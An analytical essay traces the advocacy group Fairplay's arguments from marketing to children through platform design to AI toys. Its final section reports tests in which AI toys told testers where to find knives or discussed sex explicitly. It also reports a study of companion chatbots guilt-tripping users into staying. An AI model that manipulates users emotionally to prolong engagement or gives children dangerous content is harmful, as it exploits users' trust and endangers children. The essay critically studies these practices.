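# Fairplay's theory of change: from marketing to children to engagement-driven AI design

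## Marketing as the common cause: Susan Linn's argument, 2000 to 2010

Fairplay is an American group that campaigns to change how companies sell to children and design products for them. It began in Boston in 2000 and was called Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood until 2021. Susan Linn, a psychologist, ventriloquist and puppet therapist, co-founded the group and led it until June 2015, when WBUR's *Protecting Kids From Marketing, Ads, And Commercialization* (2015) marked her departure. Her associate director, Josh Golin, succeeded her.

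An organization's theory of change is its account of what causes a problem and which actions, by whom, will end it. Readers have to piece Fairplay's together from its leaders' books, testimony, legal filings and campaigns. The first version is largely Linn's, and it holds that the cause is commercialism, meaning that companies shape children's play, schooling and media because they want to sell to them, and that the solution is to make the companies stop.

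### From puppets to protest

Before she campaigned against marketing to children, Linn appeared on *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*, a public-television program for young children, and made videos for children about illness, abuse and racism. In the 1990s she and the psychiatrist Alvin Poussaint, who ran a media center at the Judge Baker Children's Center in Boston, made a pilot for a series about an urban soccer team. McDonald's offered money. In return, according to Elton's 2012 profile of Linn, *Electric Youth*, the characters would have had to wear McDonald's shirts, or one of them would have had to work at a McDonald's. Linn and Poussaint refused, also turned down tie-in toys, and never made the series.

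In 1998 PBS, the American public broadcaster, imported *Teletubbies* from Britain and promoted it as educational for children as young as one. Linn and Poussaint replied in a 1999 article for The American Prospect that no research showed one-year-olds learned anything from the program, and that the money from toys gave broadcasters a strong reason to show it anyway. The merchandise had earned the BBC £23 million in 1997. They conceded that half an hour of television a day was unlikely to hurt a baby, but worried that a show made for babies would add to whatever babies already saw, and that other producers would copy it.

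The group grew out of a demonstration. On September 14, 2000, protesters gathered outside a New York hotel where the advertising industry was presenting its Golden Marble Awards for the best commercials aimed at children. Linn recalled in an interview with Romig (2024), *Kids identify with the puppets*, that the crowd was small but came from all over the country. At the time, one organization worked on the messages girls received, another on marketing in schools, and others on violent media. Linn concluded that commercialism linked all of these issues and that nobody was addressing what she called "the underlying problem". She and Diane Levin, a professor of education, made the same connection in *Shielding children*, published in The Christian Science Monitor also in September 2000, linking violent toys, obesity, dieting among young girls and poorer play to commercialism. A counter-conference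 followed in 2001. The awards later ceased, but Linn's only evidence that the protests ended them is the sequence of events.

### The argument of *Consuming Kids*

In *Consuming Kids*, Linn (2004) begins her argument with what children can understand. Preschoolers have trouble telling a commercial from the program around it. Slightly older children can tell the two apart but tend to believe what they see. Until about age eight, children do not understand persuasive intent, meaning that somebody chose every element of an advertisement to make them want the product. Older children understand this but often want the product anyway. Linn describes a group of elementary school pupils who all told her that commercials lie, then gave firm opinions, drawn from advertisements, on the best brand of sneaker.

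The age threshold is the best-supported step in the book's argument. Dale Kunkel, a communication researcher, told Elton that scientific studies had established it. Kunkel was not entirely independent of Linn, since a 2004 report on advertising and children by Cantor, Dowrick and colleagues for the American Psychological Association lists both among the six members of the task force. The finding also covers only children under eight. For teenagers, Linn has to argue that advertising works on emotions and insecurities that understanding it does not remove, which is plausible but harder to prove.

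Marketers know a great deal about children. They hire child psychologists, run focus groups and keep the results private. Linn's main evidence is "The Nag Factor", a 1998 study for retailers. For two weeks, 150 mothers of children aged three to eight kept a diary of purchase requests, and they recorded about 10,000, or 4.7 a day each. The study distinguished persistence nagging (asking again and again) from importance nagging (giving a reason), and sorted parents by how readily they gave in. It credited nagging with up to 46 percent of sales in key businesses that target children. The parents who held out best were the most affluent and the least likely to have a baby or toddler at home, which suggests that saying no depends on circumstances as well as firmness.

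The study is very strong evidence of intent. It is weaker evidence of effects, because the diaries counted every request, including those no advertisement had prompted, and the firm behind the study had a commercial interest in making nagging look powerful.

Linn concludes from this that one family cannot hold off an industry that spends $15 billion a year. That figure depends heavily on what one counts. James McNeal, a pioneer of research on marketing to children, gave Elton estimates of $4.5 billion for advertising alone and $50 billion for marketing of every kind. Linn's argument doesn't depend on the exact amount, because children whose parents switch off the television still encounter marketing at friends' houses and at schools with branded vending machines.

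The last step in Linn's argument is to trace these harms to one cause, marketing. When a reporter asked her to name its worst effect, she replied that it depended on the child. For one it would be overeating, for another an eating disorder, and for a third an attraction to violence. She argues that companies exploit whatever weakness they find, and that they do so out of greed. Her remedy is therefore a broad one, to stop marketing to children. Most publishers she approached had wanted a how-to guide for parents, but she thought parents could not solve the problem alone.

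### Why play matters, and a second argument

In creative play, the child supplies the story and the voices, rather than the toy or the screen. In *Consuming Kids*, Linn describes sitting on a hospital playroom floor with Annie, aged seven, who tips out a set of Lincoln Logs. The set has instructions for three buildings and just about enough logs to make them, and Annie will not build anything else. She moves on to some plastic dinosaurs, which come with a mat showing where each tree must go. When Linn's dinosaur starts to talk, Annie objects that in the movie they fight and can't talk.

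*The Case for Make Believe* (2008) took up this theme. In *Commercializing Childhood*, a Multinational Monitor interview from the same year, Linn described creative play as the foundation of learning, problem-solving and self-control, and as the way children make sense of what happens to them. She had seen children do this in therapy. One boy, playing a mother, watched impassively while Linn's puppet drowned, and she took this to mean that in his experience adults did not help. By her rule, a good toy is 90 percent child and 10 percent toy. Dolls tied to a film come with a character and a plot, and toys that sing at the push of a button leave the child little to do.

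Linn's evidence here is largely clinical, and her confidence grew. In 2000 she and Levin wrote that children "often" played less creatively with toys based on media characters, but by 2008 she had dropped the word "often".

Linn's writing combines two arguments that don't always apply to the same products. The *incentive argument* is that products harm children because their makers profit from children's attention, data or purchases. The *development argument* is that some products harm children by displacing creative play and human relationships, whatever the maker's motive. For example, the incentive argument applies to plain wooden blocks sold through commercials that teach four-year-olds to nag, even though the blocks don't displace creative play. The development argument would apply to a free video for infants, even if it came from a charity with nothing to sell.

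The two arguments also need different evidence. Internal documents and sales figures can show what a company wants from children, but only studies of children can show what a product does to them. The remedies differ too, since a ban on advertising would address the incentive argument but would not keep babies away from ad-free screens.

Linn argues that children who play creatively need less of what companies sell, so the most profitable toys will tend to be those that leave the child little to do. If she is right, the profit motive explains why the developmental harm is so common, but it does not follow that every commercial toy is harmful or that every non-commercial one is safe.

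### Objections and answers

The most common reply was that parents should say no. Linn compared this to telling an addict to say no to drugs. She still held parents partly responsible and urged them to keep babies away from screens and televisions out of older children's bedrooms, but she thought it naive or disingenuous to expect a family to resist marketing alone. Many parents disagreed with her about the remedy. *For toddlers a world laden with advertising* (Masters, 2006) reported research by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy organization, in which half of parents said food advertising greatly influenced their young children, yet 56 percent opposed policies to restrict junk-food ads.

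Greg Livingston, who co-wrote a guide to marketing to mothers and children, told Elton that companies have a right to make people of any age aware of their products. Linn answered, in an interview for the documentary *The Corporation*, that a corporation is not a person and marketing is not free speech. This is her view of what American law should be. Since the 1970s the Supreme Court has given some constitutional protection to truthful advertising but none to misleading advertising, so campaigners have a stronger legal case when they attack a false claim than when they seek a general ban.

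Livingston also said that the industry policed itself well. Linn pointed out that childhood obesity had risen while food companies were regulating themselves. The timing fits her case but doesn't prove it, since much else about children's lives changed in those years.

When The American Prospect asked Linn in 2004 whether any research showed that seeing brands very early in life caused later behavior, she said she knew of none. She said that industry did most of the research and kept it secret, and she wanted the government to subpoena it, as lawyers had done with the tobacco companies. She also argued that anyone who believes in childhood obesity must believe that marketing harms children, which does not follow. Her better evidence came from reports by the World Health Organization and the US Institute of Medicine, which documented effects of food marketing on what children prefer, ask for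 and eat.

### How Linn thought change would come

Campaigners had tried regulation before. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer on a point that affects the consumer's choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

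Linn told Romig that in the late 1970s activists persuaded the Federal Trade Commission to propose banning advertising to children under eight and junk-food advertising to those under twelve. Companies turned to Congress, which briefly cut off the agency's funding and in 1980 reduced its power to regulate children's advertising as unfair. Elton also mentions a public backlash, which Linn leaves out. In 1984 the Federal Communications Commission loosened its own rules, allowing producers to make programs solely to sell toys. Within a year, all ten best-selling toys were tied to media programs.

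Linn concluded that restoring the FTC's lost power was "really the first step", because it was now easier for the government to regulate marketing to adults than to children. She overstated the restriction somewhat. The 1980 law stops the FTC from making general rules against children's advertising on grounds of unfairness, but still allows it to bring individual cases. Everything she did afterwards also fits a political lesson. Advocates had convinced the regulator but lost in Congress, so the next attempt needed enough public support to outweigh the companies' influence.

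In *Consuming Kids*, Linn had called for a coalition across party, profession, race and class. Looking back in 2024, she said that harm has to reach many different people, some of them have to decide to act, and then someone has to bring them together. She thought stamina mattered most. Her model was the British campaign against the slave trade, which she said took seventy years. She also argued that responsibility should fall more on corporations than on parents, and that audiences must leave with hope. She had learned on early book tours not to describe the problem without offering solutions.

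In practice that meant giving parents something to do while the ban was still distant. By 2008 the group had an email list of more than 20,000 people and a guide to running school book fairs without branded merchandise. It also pressed companies one at a time. Hasbro shelved a line of dolls based on the Pussycat Dolls, a sexualized pop group, and BusRadio, which broadcast advertisements on school buses, went out of business after a campaign against it.

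### A test case: Baby Einstein

Baby Einstein, a Disney company since 2001, sold videos for infants and had reached $200 million in annual sales by 2005. On May 1, 2006, lawyers at Georgetown University filed the Campaign for Commercial-Free Childhood's *Complaint and Request for Investigation* (2006) with the FTC against Baby Einstein and a smaller rival, Brainy Baby. The complaint quoted the marketing at length, including claims that one video would help develop a baby's "understanding of what numbers mean" and that another would teach the parts of the body in three languages.

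The lawyers made two charges. The first was that the companies lacked substantiation, the reasonable basis an advertiser must have before making a factual claim. As evidence, the lawyers had a Baby Einstein representative's statement to a newspaper that the company had no data showing that children learned anything from the videos. The lawyers did not have to prove harm for this charge, because the law put the burden on the seller.

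The second charge was that the claims were false, because television could damage infants. The lawyers cited the American Academy of Pediatrics, which advised no screen time before the age of two. They also cited a study in which each daily hour of television before the age of three was associated with lower later scores in reading and memory, and another in which children who watched more spent less time with parents and siblings. This charge restated the development argument in legal terms, and it was the weaker half of the complaint. Both studies found associations, which differences between families might explain, and neither tested these videos. Daniel Anderson, a psychologist whom the lawyers quoted in support, described the evidence of harm as weak.

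The group asked for an injunction, a ban on educational claims for videos aimed at children under two, and a label carrying the pediatricians' advice. The FTC replied on December 5, 2007, that makers of such videos needed adequate substantiation for their claims, and that neither general theories of child development nor studies of materially different products would suffice. The Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood (2008) quoted this passage in a later letter to the agency. After the two companies changed their websites and promised to substantiate future claims, the FTC took no further action and did not rule on whether they had broken the law.

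A third company, BabyFirstTV, ran a subscription channel for infants that carried no commercials. It kept calling its programs educational and sent the group a cease-and-desist letter listing eight studies. Seven were about preschoolers. The eighth followed 51 babies and toddlers and found that some programs were associated with larger vocabularies and others, including *Teletubbies*, with smaller ones. The group fairly objected that the study was small and had no control group, but the result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that all screen time affects babies alike. By July 2008 the FTC had still not explicitly answered the complaint against the channel.

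Linn was pleased that Disney had dropped the word "educational" but dismayed that it faced no penalty. She told Multinational Monitor that companies would learn they could lie to parents and simply change the marketing if caught. So she found lawyers who threatened Disney with a class action. In September 2009, Disney offered refunds of $15.99 each for up to four videos per household, according to the University of Washington's *Disney offers refunds for Baby Einstein products* (2009). Linn took the story to the *New York Times*. eSchool News' *Disney issues refunds for ‘Baby Einstein’ videos* (2009) reported that she called the refund an acknowledgment that baby videos are not educational. Baby Einstein denied admitting anything and complained that critics had turned a customer-satisfaction measure into "a false admission of guilt", as quoted in Byrne's *No Nobel for Baby*.

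The victory nearly ended the group. Judge Baker, the children's center that housed the campaign, owned its name and contact list. Poussaint told Elton that Disney had complained to the center several times, and in January 2010 the center gave the campaign a month to leave. The center said only that its mission and staff did not suit an advocacy program. Linn and Golin negotiated to keep the name and the list, and moved out that February.

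According to The National Law Review, the group filed a similar complaint in 2011 against Your Baby Can Read!, a set of videos and flash cards. This time the Federal Trade Commission charged three defendants with false advertising, and two of them agreed to settle.

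## From advertisements to product design, 2010 to 2024

The complaints against Baby Einstein and Your Baby Can Read! targeted the companies' claims about their products, so a seller that dropped the claims could keep selling the videos. Over the following decade, the group turned to the products themselves, because it became hard to tell advertisements and products apart online.

Rules for American children's television require a clear break between programs and commercials. Golin (2023) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in *Written Testimony of Josh Golin* that the internet has no equivalent. On YouTube, children unpack new toys for audiences of millions. Golin cited research in which children who watched such videos nagged more, and threw more tantrums when refused, than when they watched ordinary commercials.

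In Linn's early books, advertisements harm children by making them want things. Golin adds that advertising also funds the product around it. A platform that sells advertising earns more the longer a child stays, so it has a reason to redesign everything on the screen to hold the child's attention. This is partly why he wanted Congress to ban targeted advertising to minors.

In *Who's Raising the Kids?* (2022), Linn made the related argument that companies' intent had stayed the same while their tools had grown stronger. An algorithm can pick the next video for a particular child, and a screen character the child regards as a friend can sell products to that child. This argument slightly overstates the continuity, because McDonald's wanted children to buy hamburgers, whereas a platform profits from the time a child spends on it even if the child never buys anything.

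### Complaints, campaigns and a new name

In April 2018 the group and the Center for Digital Democracy, a privacy organization, filed a complaint with the FTC about YouTube under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). The law requires companies to get a parent's permission before collecting personal data from children under 13. Google settled in 2019 for $170 million, a record under that law, and agreed to limit data collection and targeted advertising on videos made for children.

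As with the substantiation charge against Baby Einstein, the lawyers did not have to prove harm, because taking the data without permission was itself the offense. But COPPA governs data rather than design, so the settlement did not require Google to turn off autoplay. A complaint about Prodigy, a math game that schools assign to millions of elementary pupils, came closer to addressing design. It alleged that the game used manipulative features to sell subscriptions.

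In 2021 the group led an international coalition of parents, advocates and child development experts that tried to stop Facebook, now Meta, from launching a version of Instagram for younger children. Facebook paused the project on September 27. Golin credits the coalition, which had made the plan controversial. However, the *Wall Street Journal* had published the company's own research on Instagram and teenage girls on September 14, after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked it. The timing makes it hard to say how much the campaign achieved alone.

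The Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood became Fairplay in the same year. Golin described the renamed group's goal as freedom from "the false promises of marketers and the manipulations of Big Tech", adding technology companies to its original target, marketers. Its remedy changed more than its targets, because it now asked companies to build better products as well as to leave children alone. Fairplay led a coalition for rules that would make children's best interests a primary consideration in the design of any app or website children were likely to use.

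### The causal chain in Golin's testimony

In his testimony of February 14, 2023, Golin applied the incentive argument to platforms. The longer users stay and the more they do, the more data they generate. Platforms and their marketing partners use the data to target advertisements, so more time on a platform brings in more revenue. Companies therefore test different versions of a feature on real users, a practice called A/B testing, and tune their products to increase engagement, and no law requires them to consider the effect on children first.

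Company records support this part of the chain well. An internal TikTok document listed the app's two goals as time spent and users returning. In 2020 a Meta employee responded to research on teenagers who struggled to control their use. The employee worried that driving more frequent sessions would make the product "more addictive, without providing much more value", and compared intermittent rewards to slot machines.

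Golin then describes how the features lead to harm:

- **Overuse:** An endless feed gives children no natural place to stop. A third of teenagers said they woke at least once a night and checked their phones for something other than the time, and some set alarms so as not to miss notifications or game tasks.
- **Harmful content:** Algorithms choose whatever is most likely to hold a user's attention, even if it is dangerous. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened TikTok accounts in the names of teenagers and watched or liked videos about body image and mental health. Within minutes TikTok recommended videos about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.
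- **Bullying:** Public counts of likes and followers reward provocative posts, which can attract abuse.
- **Contact with predators:** Children who want a higher friend count may accept requests from strangers.

Golin presents bullying and predation as consequences of overuse, but children can experience either without spending many hours online. He mentions the game Fortnite, whose default chat settings put children in touch with adult strangers, which can harm a child on the first evening. The TikTok accounts also received dangerous videos almost immediately, although they show what the system can recommend to a teenager who likes such videos rather than what most teenagers see. Evidence about screen time therefore tests only part of Golin's case.

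The development argument remains but has narrowed. Creative play hardly appears in the testimony, where the main things that screens displace are sleep and exercise. Child development matters mainly because it explains why children cannot resist.

### The 2022 petition

On November 17, 2022, Fairplay, the Center for Digital Democracy and 19 other organizations, including the American Academy of Pediatrics, asked the FTC to ban design features that maximize minors' time and activity online. The request, Center for Digital Democracy and Fairplay's *Petition for Rulemaking to Prohibit the Use on Children of Design Features* (2022), covers everyone under 18 and includes the text of a proposed rule.

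The petitioners wanted a general rule because they thought companies were unlikely to change voluntarily, since a company that gives up an addictive feature loses users and revenue to rivals that keep it. Suing companies one at a time would catch the worst of them but leave the rest unsure what the law allowed. The petitioners were returning to the kind of rulemaking that had failed in the late 1970s, but aiming it mainly at design instead of advertising.

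The draft rule names three kinds of feature. *Low-friction variable rewards* give users something unpredictable just for scrolling, tapping or logging in, and give more to those who stay longer or return more often. The petitioners trace the technique to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose experiments showed that people and animals repeat an action for longer when the reward is unpredictable. An endless feed works this way because the next video might be dull or wonderful. So does My Talking Tom, a game where players spin a prize wheel once a day and can earn extra spins by watching an advertisement.

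*Navigation manipulation* makes it hard for a child to leave, or removes the pauses at which they might stop. In Monster High Beauty Shop, a game for young girls, pop-up advertisements appear after the player dresses a character. Even after an advertisement's timer runs out, the exit button leads to the app store.

*Social manipulation* uses a child's wish for friendship and approval. It includes public counts of likes and Snapchat's streaks, which record how many days in a row two friends have exchanged messages. One 15-year-old described a friend who phoned four times and woke him up to save their streak.

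It also includes "parasocial relationship pressure". A parasocial relationship is a one-sided emotional bond with a character or media figure. The petitioners define the pressure as the use of "an artificial or animated character or a popular influencer" to "pressure or shame a minor into taking a certain action", such as continuing to play, coming back, buying something or sharing personal information. In one of their examples, from DragonCity, caged baby dragons beg for help, and the player can free one for 50 diamonds. Getting that many diamonds usually means paying or playing for a long time.

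OpenAI released ChatGPT 13 days later. The phrase "artificial character" fits a companion chatbot, but pressure and shame may not, because a character that is always kind and available could keep a child talking without either. The broader definition of social manipulation would cover such a chatbot more easily, since it requires only that a feature use a minor's desire for relationships to increase use.

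The best evidence that these features are common is a 2022 study led by Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician. Her team examined the apps used by 160 children aged three to five who had their own devices. Of these apps, 45.9 percent manipulated navigation to prolong play, for example with pop-ups or by advancing automatically. In 24.8 percent, a character urged the child to keep playing or disapproved if the child stopped, and about a fifth used characters to promote purchases. The study did not measure how these methods affect children.

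### Autoplay and the unfairness test

The FTC's unfairness test is based on injury, benefits and whether consumers can avoid the harm. Autoplay is an example of how the petitioners apply the test and where their case is weaker.

The petitioners argue that autoplay injures children by lengthening viewing, which reduces their sleep and exercise, and that it can show them videos nobody chose. In 2019, a six-year-old saw an animated video encouraging suicide after YouTube's personalization and autoplay led to it. This is a single case, and the recommendation was as much to blame as the automatic start. The petitioners don't compare children who watched with autoplay on and with it off.

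The petitioners concede that autoplay may bring users relevant videos with less effort, but say the harm far outweighs this convenience. Companies also say that revenue from engagement keeps services cheap or free. The petitioners count this revenue only as a benefit to the business, but a free service also benefits families who could not pay for one.

The petitioners' case is strongest on whether families can avoid the harm. Children have weaker impulse control than adults, and autoplay continues unless they stop it. The petitioners also return to the research behind Linn's age threshold of eight, and add that children do not recognize bias until about twelve. They argue that these ages are unreliable online, and that even older teenagers who understand persuasion struggle to resist it. This helps with the problem Linn's argument had with teenagers, because the case now depends on self-control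 and sensitivity to rewards as well as understanding.

Parents can't watch every minute, and the settings do not help them much. In 2022 Netflix users could not turn autoplay off in the mobile app. They had to log in through a web browser to do it, and then do the same for every other service. Yet YouTube Kids had already turned autoplay off by default after a congressional subcommittee complained. That suggests a milder remedy, in which services keep autoplay but leave it off until someone turns it on. Golin asked Congress for protective defaults of this kind, whereas the petition would ban the feature for minors.

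### The dispute over screen time

Most of Golin's evidence that heavy use harms mental health comes from surveys. In one study, 48 percent of teenagers who used electronic devices for at least five hours a day had at least one risk factor for suicide. Another, of more than 11,000 European adolescents, found attempted suicide ten times as common among those with compulsive internet habits as among those with healthy ones. Neither study shows whether the internet or device use came before the distress, since unhappy teenagers may go online more. Meta's finding that Instagram makes body image worse for one in three teenage girls is limited in a different way, because it relies on self-reports from girls who already felt bad about their bodies.

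The Center for Digital Democracy and Fairplay anticipated this objection and argued that, even if distress explains some of the heavy use, the features are likely to do the most harm to children who are already distressed. A sad child may scroll to escape, and the algorithm may then recommend sadder material based on what the child watched before. Haugen described such a cycle in Meta's research on eating disorders. The argument is plausible and would justify protecting a vulnerable minority, but it is a new causal claim and needs evidence that surveys of average screen time cannot provide.

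Other researchers interpreted the averages differently. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents, including the American surveys behind the 48 percent figure. They found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. In December 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. A tiny average effect can coexist with serious harm to a few, but it does not fit the claim that platforms account for much of the youth mental health crisis.

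Experiments can separate cause from effect. Golin cites one in which economists paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks and found a small improvement in their well-being, but a study of adults provides little evidence about children.

More recent studies follow the same young people over time. In 2025 Yunyu Xiao and colleagues reported in *JAMA* on about 4,300 American children followed for four years from around age ten. Children whose use of social media or phones became increasingly compulsive had roughly double the risk of later suicidal behavior, but total screen time at the start did not predict it. In January 2026, researchers at the University of Manchester reported on 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 and found no evidence that heavier social media use or gaming led to more anxiety or depression a year later.

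Together, these results support Fairplay's concern about compulsion more than its figures for hours of use. They do not show that endless scroll or streaks cause the compulsion. Testing that would require changing one feature at a time and observing the effect on children. The companies are best placed to do this because they constantly run A/B tests. Golin asked Congress to give outside researchers access to platforms' algorithms, much as Linn in 2004 had wanted the government to subpoena marketers' research.

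### Free speech and age checks

TechFreedom, a technology policy group in Washington, argues that rules of this kind restrict speech, because a platform exercises editorial judgment when it selects and arranges posts. It also objects that the rules would lead to age verification for everyone, so adults would have to identify themselves before they could read or speak online.

The petitioners answer the free-speech objection by arguing that their rule concerns how a service keeps a child using it, regardless of what the child is watching. This argument works well for streaks and for advertisements that block the exit, but less well for recommendations, because much of the harm the petitioners describe comes from what the videos contain. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of posts as protected expression but left open whether the same is true of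 feeds that respond only to users' behavior.

The worry about age checks is harder to answer. The draft rule applies whenever a company delivers a service "to a minor", with no exception for companies that do not know a user's age. A site with a mixed audience would have to find out its users' ages or drop the features for adults too. Platforms can already estimate age to some extent, and leaked documents showed that TikTok had used machine learning to classify a third of its users as 14 or younger. Estimates would avoid asking everyone for identification, but they would misclassify some people and require analyzing personal data, which Fairplay wants to limit.

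### From the FTC to Congress

The FTC did not adopt the rule. Fairplay was already pursuing similar aims in Congress, where it helped lead the campaign for the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). The bill's central provision is a duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harms their design does to minors. A companion bill would extend COPPA's privacy protections to teenagers. Both cleared a Senate committee in July 2022, but neither got a floor vote that year. The Senate passed them together in July 2024, 91 to 3, but they expired without passing the House.

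By 2026 both chambers wanted a law but disagreed about the duty of care (Roll Call, *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide*, 2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal, a sponsor of KOSA, called a revised House version "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026). The House nevertheless passed a package without the duty in late June, by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, 2026). Several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

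On August 5 a Senate committee unanimously approved its own version of KOSA, which would still have to be reconciled with the House bill (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). On October 1, after Meta had agreed to a settlement that would pay Connecticut, advocates were still waiting for Congress to pass KOSA (Hagen, 2026, *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety*). One of them was Tammy Rodriguez, whose daughter Selena had died by suicide at 11. In 2022 the petitioners had cited the family's lawsuit against Meta and Snap.

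## Talking toys and companion chatbots, 2015 to 2026

Fairplay began campaigning against talking toys in 2015, before its petition on platform design and seven years before ChatGPT. In those campaigns, it raised most of the objections it now makes to chatbots.

### Before the chatbots

Mattel's Hello Barbie went on sale in 2015. When a child held down the doll's belt buckle and spoke, the doll sent the recording to a server, where software chose a reply from thousands of prewritten lines. The doll could bring up a child's remarks weeks later, according to *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), a report by the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund. Fairplay responded with a campaign called Hell No Barbie, objecting that a toy company was collecting what children confided to the doll and that a scripted doll left children less to imagine. Mattel withdrew the doll after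 a backlash over hacking and privacy.

In December 2016 the group joined three other organizations in a complaint to the FTC about My Friend Cayla, a doll that answered questions through a phone app. They said that Cayla recorded children without proper parental consent, that a stranger nearby could connect to it over Bluetooth, and that its script promoted Disney films. Germany's telecommunications regulator banned the doll two months later as a hidden listening device.

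In January 2017, Mattel announced Aristotle, a speaker and camera for a child's bedroom that was meant to soothe crying babies, read bedtime stories and eventually help with homework. Fairplay argued that these were a parent's jobs and collected more than 15,000 petition signatures. Two members of Congress asked Mattel about privacy. In October, Mattel cancelled the product, saying it did not fit a new technology strategy.

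Amazon released a version of its Echo Dot speaker for children in 2018. Fairplay advised parents not to buy it, and in 2019 complained to the FTC that Amazon kept children's recordings and made them hard to delete. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle federal charges over those recordings.

The group used both the incentive argument and the development argument, but regulators had legal grounds to act only on its complaints about data. No law required Mattel to show that Aristotle was good for babies, so the group had to rely on publicity.

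### The advisory's five reasons

An AI toy is a doll, plush animal or robot with a chatbot inside. Hello Barbie could say only what a writer had prepared, but an AI toy uses a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, to compose a new reply to whatever the child says. In November 2025, about 80 experts and 80 organizations joined Fairplay in advising families not to buy these toys, according to Fairplay's *AI Toys Unsafe for Kids this Holiday Season, Advisory Warns* (2025). The advisory, *AI Toys are NOT Safe for Kids*, gives five reasons.

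The advisory begins with safety. Most AI toys run on the same models as chatbots for adults, so the advisory argues that they could expose small children to harms that teenagers have already suffered. In one case, Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after consulting ChatGPT, and his family sued its maker, OpenAI. The safety argument doesn't depend on either of Fairplay's two main arguments, because a toy that tells a child where to find knives is dangerous whatever its maker's motive and however briefly the child plays with it.

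The evidence comes from tests by adults. In 2025 PIRG bought four toys but could fully test only three because the fourth would not stay online. Kumma, a $99 teddy bear made by FoloToy, told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches. In conversations of up to an hour, it also discussed sex in graphic detail. The testers raised the subject, and Murray and colleagues concede that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions, but Kumma added sexual themes that the testers had not mentioned. The other two toys, Curio's Grok (a plush rocket unrelated to the Grok chatbot) and a wheeled robot called Miko 3, refused to answer most of the dangerous questions.

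OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules, as Veltman reported in *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys. When PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, FoloToy's Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. The GoLabs AI Panda listed ten places to look for knives, and a plastic bunny from Alilo gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row (Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026)). So a company can greatly reduce this danger when it has to, though Alilo failed to do so despite a year's warning.

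Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) is harder to interpret. Staff at this children's media organization talked to three toys through accounts set to ages 6 to 13, and rated 27 percent of the replies inappropriate for children. In its own poll, only 4 percent of parents whose children used AI toys reported that the toy had ever said something inappropriate. Common Sense Media concludes that the true rate is much higher than parents report. Parents may well miss things, and a third of them were unsure, but the two figures measure different things, since the 27 percent is a share of replies, many of them to questions chosen to probe for faults, and the 4 percent is a share of families.

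The advisory's next reason is that AI toys exploit children's trust. This is mainly an argument about child development, since children who trust a machine as they would a caregiver may learn the wrong lesson about trust even if nobody profits. Fairplay adds an argument about incentives, saying that companies use this trust to market the toys and could later use it to manipulate the child.

As evidence, the advisory says that 75 percent of children aged three to ten believe Amazon's Alexa always tells the truth. The figure comes from a 2017 paper by Stefania Druga and colleagues, who studied 26 children using Alexa and several other talking devices, so 75 percent is about 20 children. The finding is a good reason to take the problem seriously, but it cannot support a percentage for children in general, and a finding about a smart speaker may not apply to a plush toy that calls itself a friend.

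The claim that AI toys disrupt relationships and resilience is based only on child development. Toys that always agree and smooth over conflict give children no practice in getting along with people who disagree with them. Fairplay admits in its advisory that nobody yet knows what happens when a child deeply trusts such a toy, and infers the harm from research on how children normally develop.

The incentive argument is most prominent in discussions of privacy. AI toys record voices, some recognize faces, and children tell their favorite toys things they might not tell a company. In 2026 PIRG found that Curio's Grok and a robotic pet from Ropet listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. The pet also photographed a tester unexpectedly, even in a mode that Ropet says prevents new photos.

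Finally, the advisory says that AI toys displace creative play and learning. Engagement-maximizing design is part of the cause of this developmental harm, because a toy that keeps drawing a child back takes time from everything else. Here Fairplay cites a Harvard Business School study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues of companion chatbots, AI systems designed to act as friends or confidants. The researchers examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In roughly two in five, the chatbot tried to keep the user there, for instance by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The participants were American adults, and the products were apps rather than toys. One of the six, a wellness app, never used these tactics, so companies can evidently build companion chatbots without them.

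PIRG's testers heard similar replies from toys. When one tester asked Miko 3 how it would feel if they left, it answered, "I would feel very sad if you went away." When another said they wanted to play with friends, the toy started a nursery-rhyme video, though PIRG could not tell whether the company had designed it to do so. At other times the toys said goodbye. The tests do not show whether such replies would keep a child playing.

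### Half the conversation

Linn and Rachel Franz, who directs Fairplay's program on early childhood, developed the argument about play in two essays. *AI Under 6* describes a child's bond with an ordinary teddy bear as a parasocial relationship, but a healthy one, because the child decides what the bear says and can use it to try out a role or work through a problem. *More Tech, Less Play* (2026) describes AI toys as "controlling half of any conversation", which leaves children reacting when they could be inventing. Annie, the girl in *Consuming Kids* who insisted that her dinosaurs couldn't talk, had a milder form of the same problem with toys that contained no electronics.

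Parents and playmates also control half the conversation, so that can't be the whole objection to AI toys. But when two children want the same ball, they have to settle it between them. Linn and Franz value such quarrels as practice in sharing and negotiation, and they think AI toys avoid them. On this view, an AI toy talks too much to replace a teddy bear and gives in too easily to replace a friend.

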